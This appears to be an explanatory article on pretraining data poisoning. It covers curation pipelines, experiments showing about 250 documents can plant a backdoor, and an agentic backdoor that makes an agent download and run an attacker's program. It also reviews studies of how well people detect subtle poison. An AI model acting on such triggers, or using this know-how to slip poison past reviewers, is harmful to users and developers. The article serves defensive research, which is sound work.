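# Can human review detect poisoned or manipulative documents in pretraining data?

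## How web text becomes training data and how it can be poisoned

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This first and longest phase of learning is called pretraining, and the collection is called the pretraining corpus. Researchers measure its size in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, each about three quarters of an English word. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

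Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data so that the model will behave as the attacker wants. Training experiments suggest that a few hundred documents can be enough, so an attacker may not need to control a large share of the web. An obvious defence is to have people read the data and remove the bad documents. How well that could work depends partly on how a corpus is built, because most of what a crawler collects is never used for training.

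### From web page to training document

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a guide to straightening bicycle wheels. The page's route into a training corpus usually starts with Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied parts of the web since 2007 and gives the copies away. Its crawler works in rounds, following links and saving the pages it reaches. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts for a two-week round.

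AI companies rarely disclose what they do with these copies. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, call the choices involved "closely guarded trade secrets". So the best view comes from groups that publish everything, such as the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how the institute turned 104 Common Crawl rounds into training data for its Olmo 3 models. Researchers call such a sequence of automated steps a curation pipeline. This one shrank the web part of the corpus as follows:

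| After this step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawling and text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Software first extracts the text, stripping away the page's code, menus and other clutter and keeping the words of the wheel guide. A blocklist of web addresses then removes spam and adult sites. Other rules drop any page that is too short or too long, has too many symbols or too few letters, is highly repetitive, or contains common spam phrases. A small language classifier removes pages that do not look like English. Together these filters remove 84.6% of the collection's documents.

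Deduplication removes most of the remaining text, since Common Crawl repeatedly visits the same pages and websites copy one another. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, developers use MinHash, which converts the short runs of words in each document into a compact set of numbers that can be compared. In the version that Penedo and colleagues used, each document gets 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight, and two documents count as duplicates if any one group matches completely. If two documents share a fraction *s* of their five-word runs, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% when *s* is 0.75. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies. They then cut long passages that recur across the corpus, such as standard page footers, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

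The surviving documents get a quality score. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document is for pretraining, which is a proxy for how well the resulting model does on benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues trained their classifier to favour text resembling a set of question-and-answer and chat data over ordinary web text. They sorted documents into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, and drew more heavily on the upper bands. In their example, the bottom 40% is discarded and the top 5% is used seven times. The wheel guide or a poisoned page might therefore be discarded at this stage, or used seven times.

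The full Olmo 3 pool, which also includes academic papers, code and an encyclopedia, holds 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents. The mix used for pretraining contains 5.93 trillion tokens, some of them repeated, from 3.87 billion documents. Other open corpora are of the same order of magnitude. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a web collection of about 6.4 billion documents and more than 3.5 trillion words, averaging 544 words per document, or roughly one single-spaced page.

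People do read some of the text, in small amounts and for particular reasons. Penedo and colleagues inspected samples by eye when they chose their extraction software. They inspected samples again after removing duplicates across all their crawls at once, because the text left in one old crawl was worse than the text removed. They found more advertisements and lists of keywords in the text that remained, which explained the difference. They based their main design decisions on benchmark scores from more than 70 small models trained on different versions of the data. At the Allen Institute, annotators helped decide which types of PDF were unsuitable because they contained personal information. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish models whose developers had annotators label sample documents for quality, then trained a classifier on the labels.

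Human review works in much the same way each time. A person reads a sample and decides on a rule or label, and software applies it to everything else. A person would see a poisoned page only if it landed in one of those samples, and they would be checking for something else, such as clutter or bank statements.

The software also does not check for sabotage. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected code from a service that opponents of AI run to feed faulty material to crawlers. Their annotators found defects in 66.5% of the code documents they checked. A public pipeline for filtering code still kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. Most of the service's code passed because the filters checked whether it had the form of code.

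Ordinary prose is less likely to pass the filters, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planted passages in real crawled pages and ran the pages through filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Of the pages whose planted text had survived extraction, 5.5% passed, compared with 7.2% when the original text was in place. The researchers do not regard this gap as significant. The result comes from a simulation using one pipeline, but it suggests that filtering removes poisoned pages at about the same rate as other pages.

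### What a poisoned document looks like

Researchers usually sort poisoning attacks by what they do to the model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) trained models on four kinds of poison. Three were designed to create a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat private instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and shifted the model's stated beliefs for every user. For someone reading the corpus, it is more useful to sort attacks by what is visible on the page.

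**Visibly odd text.** The poison in the gibberish attack contained strings of random characters, which hardly anyone would take for normal writing. Other nonsense is milder. Some website owners run programs that waste crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages. In the 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues found one such page in FineWeb, the open corpus that Penedo and colleagues built. It includes the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter scored the page as English with a confidence of 0.985, but a person who read those words would notice something was wrong. Nobody has shown that this page changed a model's behaviour, so it is a better example of how odd text gets through than of successful poisoning.

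A poisoned document may read fluently except for a trigger, a word or phrase that means nothing to the reader, such as a product code, a typing error or a username. The model learns to link the trigger with the behaviour that follows it. That link may be visible only when several such documents are compared, so a reviewer who judges one page at a time may miss it. Testing the finished model is little help to someone who does not know the trigger. In the 2024 experiments with gibberish, the poisoned models behaved like clean ones whenever the trigger was absent.

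A manipulative document can make a false or slanted claim in ordinary-looking text. The 2024 experiments included claims that one brand of printer is better than another and that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. A careful reader can look up the river lengths, but the printer claim is harder to judge because many people sincerely prefer one brand. The same sentence may be an honest opinion on one page and part of a campaign on another. Fluent, checkable falsehoods are already on the web. The service that produces faulty code also produces prose, including a report of a baseball game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. Annotators found a fabricated fact in 41.8% of the 158 text documents they examined from that service.

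Some documents fit more than one category, but the distinction matters because automated processing may remove one kind of poison and leave another before a person could review the data. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues put planted text through such rewriting, the stranger-looking poison stopped working as a signal, while about two-thirds of the belief-manipulation claims kept their meaning. At least in that test, much of the poison left after rewriting was the kind human readers would find hardest to catch, since the most easily spotted kind had been removed.

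### How to score a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 pages, of which 10 are poisoned, and flags the ones that look suspicious. The reviewer flags nine of the ten poisoned pages and one in ten of the clean pages.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Five measures describe this result:

- Prevalence is the share of all pages that are poisoned: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
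- Recall is the share of poisoned pages that the reviewer catches: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- The miss rate is the remainder: 1 of 10, or 10%. Many papers call it the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean pages that the reviewer wrongly flags: 99 of 990, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are poisoned: 9 of 108, or about 8%.

So a reviewer with 90% recall is wrong in eleven flags out of twelve. This has little to do with carelessness. There are 99 times as many clean pages as poisoned ones, and even a modest error rate on the larger group swamps the catches from the smaller. In general,

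precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

For half of the flags to be right, this reviewer could wrongly flag only nine of the 990 clean pages, a false positive rate below 1%. A prevalence of 1% is also unrealistically high. With 250 poisoned documents among ten billion, the reviewer's original error rates would give about 4.4 million false alarms for every poisoned document caught.

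How much false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with flagged pages. A developer who deletes every flagged page loses a tenth of the clean text. That may be tolerable, since developers already discard most of what they crawl, but it is less so if the deletions fall heavily on one subject or dialect. If a second person has to investigate each flag, low precision can make the review impractical. Recall determines how much poison remains in the training data.

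Calculating recall requires knowing how many poisoned documents the corpus contains. Experimenters know this number because they planted the documents. No one knows it for a real corpus, and with slanted text, two honest reviewers may disagree about which documents should count.

### Two claims about human inspection

Confidence in human inspection predates today's corpora. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that people working on poisoning have traditionally treated it as the "final backstop". The paper traces this view to a much-cited survey that attributed datasets' vulnerability to a lack of human supervision, implying that supervision would protect them. The paper questions whether this still holds now that attacks are stealthier, and tests it with human inspectors.

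Work on pretraining tends to start from the opposite assumption. Graf and colleagues write of datasets "beyond what humans can scrutinize". In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues say that developers often verify the small datasets used in later training by hand, but they consider pretraining data "to some degree unverifiable" because there is so much of it. A stronger version of this view, which neither group claims, is that human inspection is useless at such a scale.

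The two claims are less opposed than they sound because they concern different quantities. If people read a random sample of a corpus, the share of poisoned documents they catch is the share of the corpus they read multiplied by their recall, which is the fraction of poisoned documents they recognise among those they read. Anyone who trusts inspection as a backstop assumes that recall is high. The objection from scale concerns the share read, and it would hold even if every reader were excellent. Reading one document in a thousand at 90% recall would catch fewer than one poisoned document in a thousand, and would most likely miss all of a batch of 250. With triage, software ranks documents by suspicion and people read only the top of the list. Review can then work even if people read a tiny share of the corpus, provided that the poisoned documents rank near the top and people recognise them.

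## Training experiments: how few poisoned documents are enough

How accurate reviewers must be depends on how many poisoned documents they can miss without harm to the model. To estimate that number, researchers poison a corpus, train a model on it from scratch and test the model's behaviour. These experiments are expensive, so the models are small by commercial standards and each team tests only a few behaviours.

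### From a share to a number

Researchers first measured the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens were poison. The team then put every model through post-training, the shorter second phase in which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful and harmless assistant. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards, all except the backdoor for making the model comply with harmful requests. The gibberish attack also worked at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

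If poisoning required a fixed share of the training data, attacks would get harder as corpora grew. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, so 0.1% of it would be nearly six billion poisoned tokens. Few attackers could get that much text into a corpus, and a reviewer who read a few thousand random pages would probably come across some of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents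 at random positions in each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability a language model gives to an average token. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random characters. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of visibly degraded text.

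With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack also worked at every size with 500 documents, but failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked just as well on the largest model as on the smallest, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

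The same pattern appeared with a second behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, whatever their share. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the training on small, specially prepared datasets that follows pretraining. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the German backdoor's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size.

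One reason may be that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution by clean text. Another likely reason is that a rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to teach the model a different response. The second reason would not apply to slanted claims about well-known subjects, because many other web pages cover those subjects.

The figure of 250 therefore comes from a narrow setting. Producing gibberish when a trigger appears is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and its main harm is to make the model useless in those cases. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They also measured the gibberish backdoor before any post-training, so they did not show that 250 documents would affect a finished chatbot. The figure is also not an exact minimum, because they tested no amounts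 between 100 and 250.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested medical misinformation, which is closer than gibberish to a harm that people would worry about. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content from the model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks. The poisoned share was again 0.001%, but the effect was much weaker than in the gibberish experiments. What the model wrote about medicine shifted modestly, which could be harder to notice in the finished model than the complete breakdown that the gibberish backdoor caused on cue.

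### How much planted text reaches the corpus

All these doses count documents in the final training data. An attacker on the open web has to start with more, because most pages never get that far. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses for one route, text that outsiders add to pages they do not own. They broke the journey into three steps and measured each on real pages from a Common Crawl round of late 2025:

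- Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a place where outsiders could add text.
- On those pages, the extraction software kept the added text 71.9% of the time.
- Of the pages whose added text survived extraction, 5.5% passed the curation filters. Rule-based filters passed 28.8%, the language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left after that.

Each percentage applies only to the pages that got through the step before, so the chance of completing the whole journey is the product:

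0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider about that many attempts feasible with automation. They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber Wikipedia's, which make up 0.067% of the Olmo 3 data pool. The estimate for 250 documents is more relevant, because the Wikipedia comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl.

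The 0.13% estimate is uncertain. A simulation cannot show how live websites guard against automated posting, so the true share of open pages could be lower than 3.4%. Another developer's filters could be stricter or looser than the ones used for this estimate. Because the estimate multiplies several steps together, a tenfold error in any one of them could mean the attacker needs two million pages or only 20,000. The attacker would need fewer pages if the developer repeats highly rated documents, as in the Olmo 3 mix, because a surviving page could then appear several times in training.

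Curation removes some poisoned documents, so an attacker has to plant more of them. But because the filters don't target poison specifically, poisoned documents are about as rare among the remaining pages as they were before filtering, and a reviewer is not much more likely to find one.

### What survives later training

Poisoned documents matter only if they change the behaviour of the model people eventually use. To test this, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing claims that favoured one company over a rival. They used one pair each of car makers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers. They then gave the models pairs of sentences that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and recorded which sentence each model rated as more probable. An unbiased model would favour the attacker's choice about half the time, and models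 trained on clean data did so in 51% to 57% of cases.

The team then instruction-tuned the models, which means training them on examples of good conversations. None of these examples contained poison. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added before and after this step, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Before, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.1% poison | After, 0.001% poison | After, 0.1% poison |
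|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the highest dose shifted every model by about 19 points. After tuning, about 40% of that shift remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. Each company pair had only 20 test comparisons, so the two or three points remaining in the largest model could easily be noise.

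Souly and colleagues found that the success rate of their German backdoor also fell, slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text and to almost zero when they fine-tuned the model. But they fine-tuned on German questions with English answers, chosen to oppose the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who does not know what the backdoor does cannot choose such data.

The most worrying result concerns agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with up to 0.1% poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and automatically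 scored practice on command-line tasks. They tried two triggers, a rare string of characters and a type of ordinary text that users might include in a request anyway.

With the ordinary trigger and 0.1% poison, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent had an attack success rate of 92.7%. The researchers ran each of 995 test prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. In a single run, the chance was 50.9%, which is the risk to a user who makes one request containing the trigger. The researchers justify the higher figure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, which is fair from the attacker's point of view.

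The gap is wider for the rare trigger, where 10.5% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts but only 1.8% of single attempts did. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The attack must therefore have worked repeatedly on a small group of prompts and hardly at all on the rest.

Clean models never issued the command, with or without a trigger, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks. Post-training did not weaken the ordinary-trigger backdoor in the largest model. Its success rate over 32 attempts rose from an average of 30.2% right after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the model learning the format in which agents act during that stage. A developer who tested the model only before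 post-training would have underestimated the backdoor.

The backdoor became very weak at lower doses, which the team tested on the largest model with the rare trigger, in one run per dose. Success over 32 attempts was 20.0% at 0.1% poison, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The last figure corresponds to about one malicious command in 1,400 attempts. That is still above the zero the team recorded without the trigger, but success was higher at 0.0005% poison than at 0.01%, which suggests that chance plays a large part at this level.

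The kind of poison also mattered. At the same 0.1% dose, the success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.7% for the first kind and 3.2% for a second kind. The researchers consider the first, more effective kind harder to detect. Graf and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Their least conspicuous poison moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning but had no measurable effect after it. So a reviewer cannot assume that inconspicuous poison is harmless.

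### Why the thresholds differ

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, the number that had been enough to produce gibberish. The finished agent never issued the command in any of the five runs, which between them covered three model sizes and both triggers. This result doesn't contradict the earlier one once the amount of text involved is taken into account.

| Behaviour and largest model tested | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
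|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 100 | 168,000 | 0.00006% | No backdoor |
| Gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Backdoor works |
| Agent command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion parameters | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% of prompts |
| Agent command, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts |
| Agent command, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% of prompts |

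The documents in the agent experiments averaged about 200 tokens, roughly an eighth the length of those in the gibberish experiments, so 250 of them contained fewer tokens than the 100 documents that had failed to produce gibberish. It is fairer to compare the successful gibberish attack with the 2,500-document agent run, which had slightly more poisoned text and barely worked.

The task and the timing might explain that second difference, which length cannot. The agent has to reproduce an exact command in a setting absent from its pretraining data, and the researchers measured this after three further stages of training. The gibberish backdoor needed no exact wording and was tested without further training. Harder behaviours probably need more poison, but no experiment has yet compared simple and complex behaviours with everything else held equal.

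Older results fit a threshold based on the absolute number of poisoned tokens. On a corpus of 100 billion tokens, Zhang and colleagues found a clear gibberish effect when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned but not at 0.0001%, which puts the threshold between 100,000 and one million poisoned tokens. Later experiments, on corpora of very different sizes, narrowed it to between 168,000 and 420,000.

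For poison without a trigger, a rough check using the company-preference results suggests that the amount of poison is a better guide to its effect than its share of the training data, though not a perfect one. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more poison for larger models. Their 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% received about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points before tuning. Their 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% received about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points before tuning. The results were less consistent for another pair of models, where about 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2.

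These shifts also took many more than 250 insertions. If the passages averaged about 37.5 words, as in the web simulation, 260,000 tokens would be about 5,000 insertions, drawn from only 40 different passages for each company pair. The vaccine study used 2,000 articles. Neither study looked for the smallest amount of poisoned text that works, but nobody has shown that 250 documents can change what a model appears to believe.

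### Whether larger models are at greater risk

Commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments, and the findings on whether larger models are more vulnerable are mixed. Hu and colleagues report that success rose with size. With the ordinary trigger and 0.1% poison, it was 13.1% in the smallest of their three models, 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied poisoned fine-tuning data and concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Souly and colleagues found almost no difference between sizes. In the company-preference experiments, larger models kept less of the effect after instruction tuning.

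Part of the disagreement comes from what each team held constant. In the main agent experiments, every model read the same 100 billion tokens and therefore the same poison, so only model size varied. In the gibberish experiments, the corpus grew with the model while the amount of poison stayed the same. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document but also read more clean text, the two effects could cancel out, producing the flat line the researchers saw.

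The company-preference results need another explanation, because the larger models received more poison but ended up less biased. Instruction tuning may affect product preferences and backdoors differently. Ordinary conversations may influence how a model talks about products, but they are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger, so training on them would not remove the backdoor. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training teaches their agents to use tools without correcting the false knowledge planted earlier. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

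The evidence for rising risk is also weaker than the averages make it look. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter agent, identical except for their random starting points, ended with success rates ranging from 24.4% to 83.5%. The trend also does not hold in the single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, where the middle-sized model reached 20.8%, the smallest 0.6% and the largest 0.8%. The largest model was trained on more clean text than the middle one, so dilution may have played a part after all, or the differences may be due to chance.

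None of the experiments gives developers reason to expect that scale alone will protect a model. Developers also cannot know which behaviour an attacker wants, so screening has to be good enough to stop the one that needs the fewest poisoned documents. On present evidence, an attacker needs about 250 documents in a corpus of any size, and reviewers would have to find well over half of them to leave only 100, which was too few to work.

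## Experiments in which people looked for poisoned samples

Reviewers can find well over half of the poisoned documents only if they recognise one when they see it. Several research teams have measured this ability by showing people poisoned samples, usually mixed with clean ones, and counting how many they picked out. The samples were tiny photographs, single sentences, short programs and requests to a chatbot, not pretraining documents, so the results should be applied to web pages with some caution.

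### Forty-eight inspectors

The largest test comes from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), who questioned the "final backstop" view. For *META-SIFT*, they recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies. The test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and ships. Each photograph is labelled with its category, which a model learns to predict from the picture.

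The team built 16 sets of 1,000 pictures and poisoned 100 pictures in each set, using a different method for each. Three inspectors reviewed each set. No inspector saw more than one set, so practice on one method could not help with another. Inspectors saw each picture with its label and decided whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

| What the attacker changed | Methods tested | Poisoned pictures caught | Poisoned pictures missed |
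|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 91.67% | 8.33% |
| Label and picture | 10 | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| Picture only, subtly | 5 | under 14% | over 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures. If that rate was similar in every set, an inspector looking for false labels made about 92 correct flags and 82 wrong ones, so just over half of the flags were right. For subtle changes to the picture, the same assumption gives at most 14 correct flags and about 82 wrong ones, while flagging one picture in ten at random would have caught about ten of the poisoned pictures.

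The figure for label changes is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because it comes from one method and three inspectors. But the ten methods that changed both the label and the picture, tested with 30 inspectors, gave nearly the same result.

### Why the label mattered

When a poisoned sample has a false label, an inspector can compare the label with the sample itself. Even an inspector who knows nothing about data poisoning can see that a photograph of a ship labelled "dog" is wrong.

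Pretraining text has no separate labels that could contradict it, because the model learns only to predict the text itself. A reader therefore has to find the fault inside the text. Sometimes this is easy, as when a normal paragraph breaks off into random characters. Otherwise the reader is in much the same position as the inspectors who looked at correctly labelled pictures and missed more than 86% of the poison.

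The results for pictures may overstate how much subtle text poison people would miss. Some changes to a picture are too faint for anyone to see, and the CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels square. In text, a changed word is always visible, even if the reader has no reason to suspect it.

### People compared with software

Zeng and colleagues wanted to know who or what could pick out a small sample of clean data, not how to clean a whole dataset. Many automated defences need a sample that is known to be clean, and they tolerate very little contamination in it. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned samples when it had 100 clean pictures, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Another method, for removing backdoors, failed when 8 of its 1,000 reference pictures were poisoned.

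Even if inspectors catch nine poisoned pictures in ten, they can leave more than the 0.8% poison that defeated the backdoor-removal method. If an attacker changed both labels and pictures to poison 10% of a set, and the developer deleted everything the inspectors flagged, about 1.3% of the remaining set would still be poisoned.

The researchers gave the same job to five existing automated methods and to their own, Meta-Sift. Meta-Sift looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does badly on the other, since poisoned samples tend to follow different patterns from clean ones. Each method had to select 1,000 clean pictures. The score compares the share of poison in the selection with the share in a random selection, so 0 means no poison and 100 means no better than chance. The inspectors' scores below are calculated from their error rates.

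| What the attacker changed | Inspectors | Five existing methods | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | about 10 | 20 to 451 | 0 |
| Label and picture | about 13 | 3 to 733 | 0 |
| Picture only, subtly | about 95 | 0 to 1,000 | 0 |

People beat all the existing methods on false labels and nearly all of them when both label and picture had changed. On subtle changes, both people and the existing methods were nearly useless. Zeng and colleagues conclude that people did worse than most of the automated methods on these changes, but their detailed results are more mixed. They tried five methods on three subtle attacks, and only seven of the 15 results were better than random selection.

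Meta-Sift earned its perfect scores on an easier task than the inspectors had. It could choose the 1,000 pictures it rated safest out of 50,000, while the inspectors had to decide about every picture they were shown. The share of poison also differed between the two tests. When the researchers asked Meta-Sift for larger selections from a collection of traffic signs, its precision against a subtle attack held for selections of up to about 2,000 pictures, or 5% of the total. A developer could use such a method to find a clean reference sample, but not to clean a whole corpus, because that would mean discarding the other 95%. Meta-Sift also relies on a model's errors in predicting labels, so it would have to be adapted for pretraining text.

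### Readers of film reviews

The most careful test on prose is in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025). The researchers paid seven students, all native English speakers, to read short extracts from film reviews. The extracts came from a dataset for training software to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and the researchers had poisoned some of them in ten ways.

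Before the main task, the students judged whether 220 texts were positive or negative, rated how closely poisoned versions resembled the originals, and then did a practice round with examples and explanations. In the main task, they read 400 texts in pages of 20. Half the texts on each page were poisoned, and the students had to pick out the ones that stood out as likely poison.

People still missed many of the poisoned reviews. They missed 22.1% of the most conspicuous kind, which had an out-of-place phrase in the middle of the review. The miss rate averaged 48.9% across the five older kinds of poison and 64.4% across five subtler kinds that You and Lowd designed, where it ranged from 45.0% to 76.4%.

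One of the older kinds escaped notice 93.6% of the time but changed the trained software's answer in only 10.9% of cases. The subtler versions succeeded 72.0% to 99.8% of the time, so an attacker could get past most readers without losing much effectiveness. You and Lowd compare the miss rates with the share of clean texts that the students correctly passed, which they show on a chart. If the two are equal, readers are treating poisoned and clean texts alike.

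The students' first task, judging whether each review was positive, also shows when checking labels would help. For one of the older kinds of poison, their judgements matched the attached label only 17.7% of the time, so anyone comparing text and label would have caught most of it. When the students instead looked for texts that stood out, they missed 37.9% of the same kind. For the subtler versions, their judgements matched the label at least 93.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for untouched reviews, so checking labels would not have helped.

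People noticed things that simple software measures did not detect. The reviews with the out-of-place phrase scored highest on a widely used measure of how faithfully a reworded text preserves the original, but the students caught them more often than any other kind.

### Readers of code

Code is a useful test because it is text and experienced readers know what normal code looks like. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave three software engineers three sets of 375 samples each. The engineers had at least four years of experience with the programming language. The researchers explained data poisoning and backdoors to them but did not tell them what the triggers would look like. The samples came from training data that was 5% poisoned, and the reported detection rates are consistent with 15 poisoned samples per set.

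In the first set, every poisoned sample contained the same piece of code. All three engineers found all the poisoned samples, in 44 minutes on average. In the second set, the added code varied, and they found 88.9% of the poisoned samples in 67 minutes. The third set contained subtler poison that Yang and colleagues had developed. The engineers spent 126 minutes on it. Two of them found one poisoned sample each, and the third found none.

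The paper reports a false positive rate of 97% for the third set. This appears to be the share of flags that were wrong, rather than the usual share of clean samples that were flagged, since the engineer who found no poisoned samples has a rate of 100%. The other two engineers' rates are consistent with 19 wrong flags out of 20 and 22 out of 23. The set had about 360 clean samples, so these two engineers flagged about 5% and 6% of them. They flagged 6.7% of the poisoned samples, which means they were hardly more likely to flag a poisoned sample than a clean one.

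Yang and colleagues interviewed the engineers afterwards, and the answers explain the perfect score on the first set. While skimming, one engineer felt they had seen a statement before, found that it appeared three times, and used the code editor's search function to find every other copy. Another engineer did the same, but searching did not work on the second set, so that engineer had to read the code again. On the third set, the first engineer saw no pattern and ended up flagging code that looked messy.

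The engineers succeeded by noticing repetition, which depends on how common the poisoned samples are. They had 15 in 375, so a reader would meet one about every 25 samples. If 250 poisoned documents were spread among ten billion, a reader would meet one about every 40 million documents and would never see a second to compare it with. The search step would still work, because if a person recognised one poisoned document for some other reason, software could search the whole corpus for similar ones.

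Another test used 100 code samples for each attack, 25 of them poisoned. The readers were six computer science undergraduates in two groups of three. One group had learned about backdoors in images and the other about backdoors in text, and each group decided by majority vote. Both groups caught at least 92% of the poisoned samples when the poison was conspicuous. With two subtler kinds of poison, the group that knew about images caught only 32% and the group that knew about text caught only 40%. Their precision was between 38% and 55%, which implies that they wrongly flagged between 11% and 17% of the clean samples, so they still did better than guessing.

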